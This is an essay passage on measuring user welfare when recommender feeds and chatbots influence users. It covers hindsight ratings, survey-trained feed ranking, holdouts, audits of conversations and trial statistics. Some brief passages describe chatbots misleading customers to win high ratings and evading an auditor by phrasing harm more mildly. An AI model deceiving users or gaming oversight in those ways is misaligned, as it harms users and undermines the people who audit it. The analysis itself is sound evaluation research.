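A company deciding whether to release a new version of the Portuguese tutor can measure little besides what users do and say, and the tutor influences both. If the tutor has convinced the woman that easy exercises are good teaching, she will sincerely give it a high rating.

Users' welfare can still be measured, because a system rarely distorts every measure at once. Praise can raise a learner's rating of a Portuguese lesson, but it can't help her understand a stranger speaking the language. Every test has a weakness, so a company learns most when tests with different weaknesses agree.

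### Ratings now and ratings later

The easiest method is to ask people how much they liked a video or a reply right after they see it. These ratings are mainly useful for the first view, as one more reaction during use, because people give them before they have had time to think or to learn how things turned out. A system trained on them learns to produce what people like in the moment.

A hindsight rating is closer to reflective endorsement because people give it once they know the outcome. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, showed how far hindsight ratings can differ from immediate ones. They asked 200 people to shop with a chatbot for a product that met a set requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Only the chatbot could see the products' features. Half the participants used a version trained on ratings given at the end of a conversation, and half used one trained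 on ratings given after a simulated purchase. Another language model had simulated the customers during training.

Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating at once | Rating in hindsight | Regret | Objective score |
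|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% | −0.16 |
| Hindsight ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% | 0.43 |

The objective score was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $500 when a suitable option was available for $400 scored 0.8. A company that collected only immediate ratings would have judged the two chatbots about equal.

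When a customer rates a chatbot right after buying a television, the rating depends partly on the customer's expectations, which the chatbot can raise by lying about the television. In Liang and colleagues' method, a separate model that need not see the conversation simulates what happens after the purchase. The simulations may be wrong, but the chatbot can't make the simulated outcomes look better by misleading the customer.

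However, the researchers set the requirement and kept it fixed, so the chatbot could change what people believed about a television but not whether they needed 8K. If it had persuaded a real customer to stop wanting 8K, that customer might have given it an excellent rating in hindsight. Hindsight ratings are therefore better for correcting false expectations than for detecting changed wants, and Alice would still give her diet assistant full marks.

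### How survey answers come to rank a feed

Platforms can't ask users about every video, so they train models to predict how users would answer. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes one such system. Each day, the company asks a random sample of people to rate, from 1 to 5, how well a video they have just seen matches their interests. It weights the answers to correct for who sees and completes the survey, then reduces them to two categories.

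A small model learns to predict the category, partly from the main ranking model's existing predictions, such as how likely the person is to engage with the video. It can then score videos that nobody has rated, and the ranking system promotes those with high scores and demotes those with low ones. When the model predicted a match, it was right 63.2% of the time, compared with 48.3% for the company's earlier rules. In a test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

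Survey answers are scarce. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that surveys appear on about 0.5% of video views at the Chinese video company Kuaishou and that people respond to fewer than 2% of them, which is less than one answer per 10,000 views. Kuaishou's engineers therefore gave the survey data its own part of the recommendation model, so that the far more plentiful data on clicks and watch time would not outweigh it.

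A platform also has to decide how much a prediction should affect the ranking. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Retentive Relevance*, give the rule that Meta tested. If p is the predicted probability of a favourable answer, the final score is

$$s_{\text{final}} = s_{\text{base}} + \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if } p > 0.76 \\ -\beta\,(0.38 - p) & \text{if } p < 0.38 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

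where α and β are weights the company sets. If β were 0.5, a video with a prediction of 0.2 would lose 0.09 points. Videos in the middle keep their original score because the prediction is too uncertain.

#### When the prediction becomes the target

The survey question determines what such a system optimizes for. Meta asked people how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. Adding their answers to a model that predicted who would come back the next day raised its accuracy from 78% to 83%. Adding answers to "Was this video worth your time?" did not improve it. A company that chooses its survey question by how well the answers predict return visits is therefore still measuring retention, and may have discarded a question closer to what users endorse. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their 14-day test doesn't establish longer-run value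 to users.

Kuaishou's engineers tested the survey question "Are you satisfied with this video?" by comparing users' answers with their behaviour. Satisfied users had engaged with the video more than they usually did, and dissatisfied users less. Li and colleagues took this as evidence that the answers were valid. But a survey is most useful where it disagrees with engagement, since answers that always matched engagement would add no information.

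Ranking by predictions also puts a disproportionate number of videos that the model overrates at the top of the feed. Suppose predictions and real answers have a correlation of 0.2, which one platform told Cunningham and colleagues was typical. A video whose prediction is two standard deviations above average will then get real answers only about 0.4 standard deviations above average. Publishers can learn to make more of the videos that the model overrates.

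A subtler problem is that a feed can improve users' real answers by changing their interests. After a year of crash videos, the man may truthfully say that another one matches his interests very well, partly because the feed has changed what interests him.

*USM* (2024), which describes surveys in a short-video feed, recommends using the answers both to judge A/B tests and to train the model that ranks the feed. If the company uses the same question for both, it loses its independent check. It could keep a second question out of training and ask it about randomly chosen videos, including some that the ranking system would not have shown.

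### Choices made in advance

The man could decide at noon what his feed will show him at midnight. His choice would be an estimate of what he wants for his later self, made before temptation affects him, so it serves the second view. People have made similar choices by setting daily limits on their own phone use that took effect the next day.

Researchers could learn more by having the app follow these choices only most of the time. Suppose people choose their midnight feed at noon, and the app follows the choice on a random 90% of nights and shows the ordinary feed on the rest. People still have a reason to choose carefully. The researchers can then ask every morning how people feel about the night before. If people are happier after the nights when the app followed their choice, their reflection in the morning gives some support to their judgement at noon.

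The limits a user sets in advance are not a reliable test of influence if the feedback loop has changed those limits too. A man might loosen his limits each month because he has come to think of two hours of crash videos as normal. A record of his earlier limits would reveal the change, but not which limits were better for him. Advance choices can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to the loop. Someone who blocks all videos after eleven at night may miss a video message from a friend whose flight has been cancelled.

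### Willingness to pay

Economists estimate what access to a product is worth by offering people real choices between the product and money. This method applies the first view to more deliberate choices, because handing over $20 takes more thought than clicking. It also lets economists compare very different products on one scale.

However, dependence also raises the price people put on a product. Parfit's addict would pay a lot for tomorrow's injection, and a seller could mistake this for a large benefit. Prices also depend on income and on what other people are doing. For example, the students wanted payment to leave TikTok while others stayed, but would have paid for everyone on campus to leave.

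A company can partly separate value from dependence by asking users for their price twice, before and after a randomly chosen group spends a month without the product. If that group's price falls from $50 to $15 while the control group's stays at $50, much of the first price reflected habit, or people had wrongly expected to miss the product. If the price stays at $50 in both groups, habit is a less likely explanation. The break has to be long enough for the habit to fade, and nobody knows in advance how long that takes.

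### Randomised withdrawal

Deactivation experiments estimate the effect of continuing to use a product, relative to whatever people do instead, by comparing people who stop using it with people who keep using it. Participants therefore don't have to know how the product affects them. Researchers can use the method with any of the views, depending on whether they measure people's wish to return, considered judgement, health or tastes.

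Because of the feedback loop, the results of this method depend on when researchers measure them. If they withheld an addict's drug for only one day, the drug would appear to make the addict's life better, because missing an injection hurts. A trial of a habit-forming app could mislead in the same way if it measured mood only in the first few days. Measuring mood after three days, four weeks and twelve weeks would show whether an early drop lasted.

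Withdrawal can also come too late to reverse a change, since someone who has developed a taste for crash videos may look for them elsewhere. Researchers would have to start with new users to find out whether the feed caused the taste.

### Long-running holdout groups

In a holdout, a company keeps a random group of users on an older version while everyone else receives updates. Comparing the two groups gives an estimate of the updates' combined effect. If the company also measures both groups' tastes, it can apply the fourth view, using the older version as the baseline.

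Cunningham and colleagues report that in 2018, after changing its ranking to favour "meaningful social interaction", Facebook kept a holdout group of users on the old ranking for six months. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between this group and users of the new ranking. In another holdout test, the change had increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction with the product by 0.5%. A change can therefore make people slightly more satisfied with a product without noticeably improving their lives.

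A holdout group is never fully isolated from the feedback loop. Its members see posts by people who use the new version, and the older version they use may keep learning from their clicks. People may also leave one version faster than the other, so a survey of those who remain compares two different populations. Researchers need to count everyone they assigned to each version, including those who left.

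It is also hard to know how long a holdout should last. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) found little or no published research on how long a change to a recommender takes to affect users' experience or how long the effect lasts. The platform it describes surveyed readers every week, and very few responded.

### Outcomes outside the product

The third view gives the most weight to outcomes such as how well the woman can follow a stranger's Portuguese or how well the man sleeps. These outcomes also help settle disputes within the second view, because someone who learns that their Portuguese hasn't improved can reconsider how much they liked the lessons.

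A company can spoil an outside measure by training on it. A tutor rewarded for exam results may teach only what is on the exam. A feed rewarded for longer sleep might count a nurse's short sleep after night shifts as a failure. It is safer to keep some outcomes out of training and to change the test from time to time.

Any single outcome covers only a small part of a person's life. A man who sleeps eight hours a night may still be lonely. Broader questionnaires cover more, but they again rely on the user's own judgement, which the system may have altered.

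### Audits of conversations

A company can also check chatbot conversations for signs of harm. The audit of Claude by Sharma and colleagues estimates how often conversations risk disempowering users. It is closest to the second view because it looks for judgements and actions that don't fit people's values, but it doesn't rely on their approval.

The audit used a small model to discard irrelevant conversations and a larger one to rate the rest. In a check, the small model kept almost 90% of the conversations it should have. Privacy rules limited the researchers to one conversation at a time, so they could not see harm that appeared later.

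Rare harms are also hard to count. Suppose that 760 in a million conversations are seriously misleading and that an auditing model catches all of them. If it also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others, it will add about 999 false alarms, and more than half of the flagged conversations will be harmless. People then have to check a sample before anyone can trust the total.

Audits are most useful for finding problems that other methods can then test. For example, they found that signs of severe vulnerability appeared in about one conversation in 300, and that more vulnerable users were more likely to have conversations that could disempower them. But if a company trained a chatbot to avoid being flagged by the auditor, the chatbot might learn to do the same harm in milder language.

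### A trial that finds the gain and misses the loss

A company can measure welfare honestly and still make a poor decision. In an invented trial, one gives 500 users a new version of its video feed and keeps another 500 on the old one. Average use rises by 12%, from 50 to 56 minutes a day. In the morning, users rate the previous evening's videos from 0 to 100, and the new version scores 2 points lower.

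If daily use has a standard deviation of 30 minutes, the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about 2.3 to 9.7 minutes, so the company can be confident that use has gone up. The ratings have a standard deviation of 20. The standard error of the difference is therefore

$$SE = 20\sqrt{\frac{1}{500} + \frac{1}{500}} \approx 1.26$$

and the 95% interval runs from a loss of about 4.5 points to a gain of about 0.5. Because it includes zero, the dashboard reports "no significant change" in ratings.

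Suppose the company values each extra 1% of use at 1 unit and each rating point at 10 units. On its best estimates, the new version gains 12 units from higher use and loses 20 from lower ratings, so the company should not release it. But if the company treats every non-significant result as zero, it ignores the loss because it measured it too imprecisely, and releases the new version.

If the true loss is 2 points, a trial of this size has only about a 35% chance of detecting it. To have an 80% chance, the company would need

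$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 20^2}{2^2} \approx 1{,}568$$

users in each group. These must be users who answer. If only 2% did, which is still more than at Kuaishou, the company would have to send the survey to 78,400 people per group, and those who answered might not be typical.

Real effects are often smaller than the loss of 0.1 standard deviations in this example. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking typically shift broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Detecting a change of 0.05 would take about 6,272 answers per group. An internal Facebook document described the company's sentiment measures as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

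#### Making the loss easier to see

Collecting ratings before the trial as well can reduce the number of users needed. If people's earlier ratings have a correlation of 0.7 with their later ones, adjusting for them cuts the number from 1,568 to about 800 per group. The earlier ratings must come from before anyone uses the new version.

The company can also withhold the feed unless the test rules out a loss larger than it will accept. For example, it could set the limit at 1 point beforehand and release the feed only if the whole confidence interval lies above −1. The invented feed would fail this test. For a harmless feed to have an 80% chance of passing, the test would need about 6,272 users per group, which is feasible for a large platform but perhaps not for a small one.

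Small losses are also easier to detect once they add up. If ten releases each cause a 2-point loss, a comparison with a holdout group of 500 users who kept the original version would easily reveal the total loss of 20 points.

Finally, the average loss of 2 points could hide a loss of 20 for one person in ten. If the company knew in advance which tenth to examine, it would have about 50 of those people in each group and a standard error of 4 points, small enough to detect the loss. Participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop disagreed about how often ranking changes affect some groups much more than others. But the possibility is a good reason to choose a few vulnerable groups before the trial starts, because searching through dozens afterwards would turn up differences by chance.

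A company should measure the particular harm it has reason to expect, as well as users' overall well-being. One platform at the workshop found that it could reduce teenagers' unwanted contact from strangers, but that raising their general well-being was quite difficult.

### Measuring chatbot users over months and years

*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that language researchers move from judging a chatbot's replies to measuring how its users change. Someone who mentions depressive thoughts ten times in one conversation may be curious about the subject or exploring it, while someone who mentions them once a week for ten weeks may be at much higher risk. The amount of text could be the same in both cases, so a system that tracks text but not elapsed time could treat the two people alike.

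The proposal calls for measures of how people's behaviour changes as they use a chatbot, datasets that follow the same people for long periods, and training methods that use the results. It would draw on psychologists' existing questionnaires about loneliness, values, dependence and skills. Models might also estimate a person's answers from that person's writing, which would avoid repeated surveys.

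Mitchell and colleagues compare three ways to collect the data. Randomised trials can show what causes a change, but they usually last weeks, people drop out, and participants may act differently because researchers are watching. Records of ordinary use cover more people and longer periods, but can't separate a chatbot's effects from those of a divorce or a new job, and companies keep most of these records private. Simulated users let researchers study dangerous conversations without exposing anyone to them, but the simulations become less realistic over long periods and can't reveal risks absent from the model's training data. The researchers therefore recommend combining the three.

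Estimating someone's state of mind from text is the weakest part of the plan. A person who never mentions loneliness may still be lonely. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such estimates are weak approximations unless researchers validate them properly.

The problem gets worse if the estimates become a training reward, as the proposal suggests. A chatbot rewarded for lowering estimated loneliness could do so by comforting people, encouraging them to see friends, or changing the subject whenever they sounded lonely. Researchers could still use the estimate in training if they regularly compared it with questionnaires and records of social contact that were never part of the reward.

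Mitchell and colleagues also want training to penalise "preference degradation" over time. Better data could show that the widower now prefers his chatbot to his card game, but data alone can't show whether his preferences have degraded, because that depends on which of the four views is right.

### When a system should make no recommendation

A system that can only roughly estimate welfare could hold back when it doesn't expect to help. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, tested this idea in a simulation of people choosing where to go after work. The simulation defines a trip's net benefit as the value of the activity minus the cost of travel, which people can't recover if, for example, a restaurant disappoints them.

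Under the first rule, the system recommends a place only if the user is likely enough to gain from going. Let V be the estimated value of the activity, C the estimated cost of travel and σ the system's uncertainty about the user. The system may recommend the place if

$$\Phi\left(\frac{V - C}{\sigma}\right) \geq \alpha$$

where Φ converts the ratio into a probability and α is the required level of confidence. Under the second rule, the system compares the place with the best alternative it knows of, and recommends it only if the expected regret is at most ε:

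$$\max_j\,(V_j - C_j) - (V - C) \leq \varepsilon$$

Suppose a restaurant across town has a value of 0.5 and a travel cost of 0.4, while a café nearby has a value of 0.35 and a cost of 0.1. With σ at 0.3, the user has a 63% chance of gaining from the restaurant, so it passes the first rule if α is 0.6. But the restaurant's net benefit is 0.1 and the café's is 0.25, so the expected regret of choosing the restaurant is 0.15. The restaurant therefore fails the second rule if ε is 0.1, and the system can recommend the café instead.

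If no recommendation passes the threshold, the system recommends nothing and people choose for themselves. A stricter threshold raises the quality of the remaining recommendations but makes them rarer. If people gain 0.05 on average by choosing alone, a system that recommends 80% of the time with an average gain of 0.2 gives them 0.17 overall. One that recommends half the time with an average gain of 0.35 gives them 0.20. One that recommends 10% of the time with an average gain of 0.4 gives them only 0.085. The best threshold is therefore between always recommending and never recommending.

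The simulation had 250 travellers in an artificial city. Recommenders learned from the travellers' feedback for 59 days, and the researchers compared results on day 60, averaging over five runs. The last column shows how many people did worse by following a recommendation than in a matching run without recommendations.

| Policy | Average net benefit | Trips with a net loss | Recommendations withheld | People worse off |
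|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 0.052 | 41.5% | 100% | – |
| Ordinary recommender | 0.089 | 36.7% | 33.2% | 39.7% |
| Likely gain (α = 0.6) | 0.231 | 24.8% | 62.0% | 32.2% |
| Limited regret (ε = 0.94) | 0.242 | 22.8% | 45.4% | 31.3% |
| Perfect knowledge of tastes | 0.377 | 17.6% | 40.9% | 27.8% |

Limiting regret cut the share of people who were worse off by about a fifth. It also closed about half the gap in average benefit between the ordinary recommender and one that knew everyone's tastes perfectly. The ordinary recommender's advantage over no recommendations was smaller than the variation between its runs, so it may not have helped.

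The ranking of the policies stayed the same in 34 of 35 checks with different settings. But Uğurel and Yabe had no data from real travellers, and real platforms may not be able to estimate travel costs and tastes as accurately. Their simulation also leaves out the hardest part of the feedback loop, because travellers become more willing to follow recommendations after accepting a few, but the system doesn't change their tastes. A feed that had given someone a taste for crash videos could correctly predict a gain from showing another one and pass both rules. To prevent this, the system would have to estimate the gain using the tastes the person would have had under a chosen baseline.

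Abstaining also means different things in different products. A travel app can show nothing, and a feed can end the session. A chatbot has no neutral way to stay silent when the widower asks about his card game, but it could help him list his own reasons or suggest he ask one of the other players.

### What a pattern of results means under each view

Even perfect measurements would not settle every disagreement. In the invented trial, a larger sample could confirm that the new feed increases use and lowers the morning hindsight ratings. Defenders of the first view could still say that people know the feed well and keep choosing it, while defenders of the second would trust those ratings. The table shows how defenders of each view would interpret three patterns of results, and what else they would need to know.

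| Result | Continued use | Reflective endorsement | Genuine needs | Limits on influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use rises and hindsight ratings fall | Probably a benefit, if people keep using it once they know it well and can easily leave | Probably a harm, if people were informed and had time to think | Unclear without measures of sleep, health, skills and relationships | Unclear until someone compares people's wants with a baseline |
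| Use and hindsight ratings both rise | A benefit | Probably a benefit, unless the system changed how people judge | Still unclear, because people can approve of something that harms them | Acceptable only if any change in wants stays within the limits |
| Wants change and needs are met | A benefit if people freely keep using it | A benefit if people approve of the change and know how it came about | A benefit if the system meets needs better than the alternative and did not create them | Unacceptable if the change exceeds the limits, unless an exemption covers changes people asked for |
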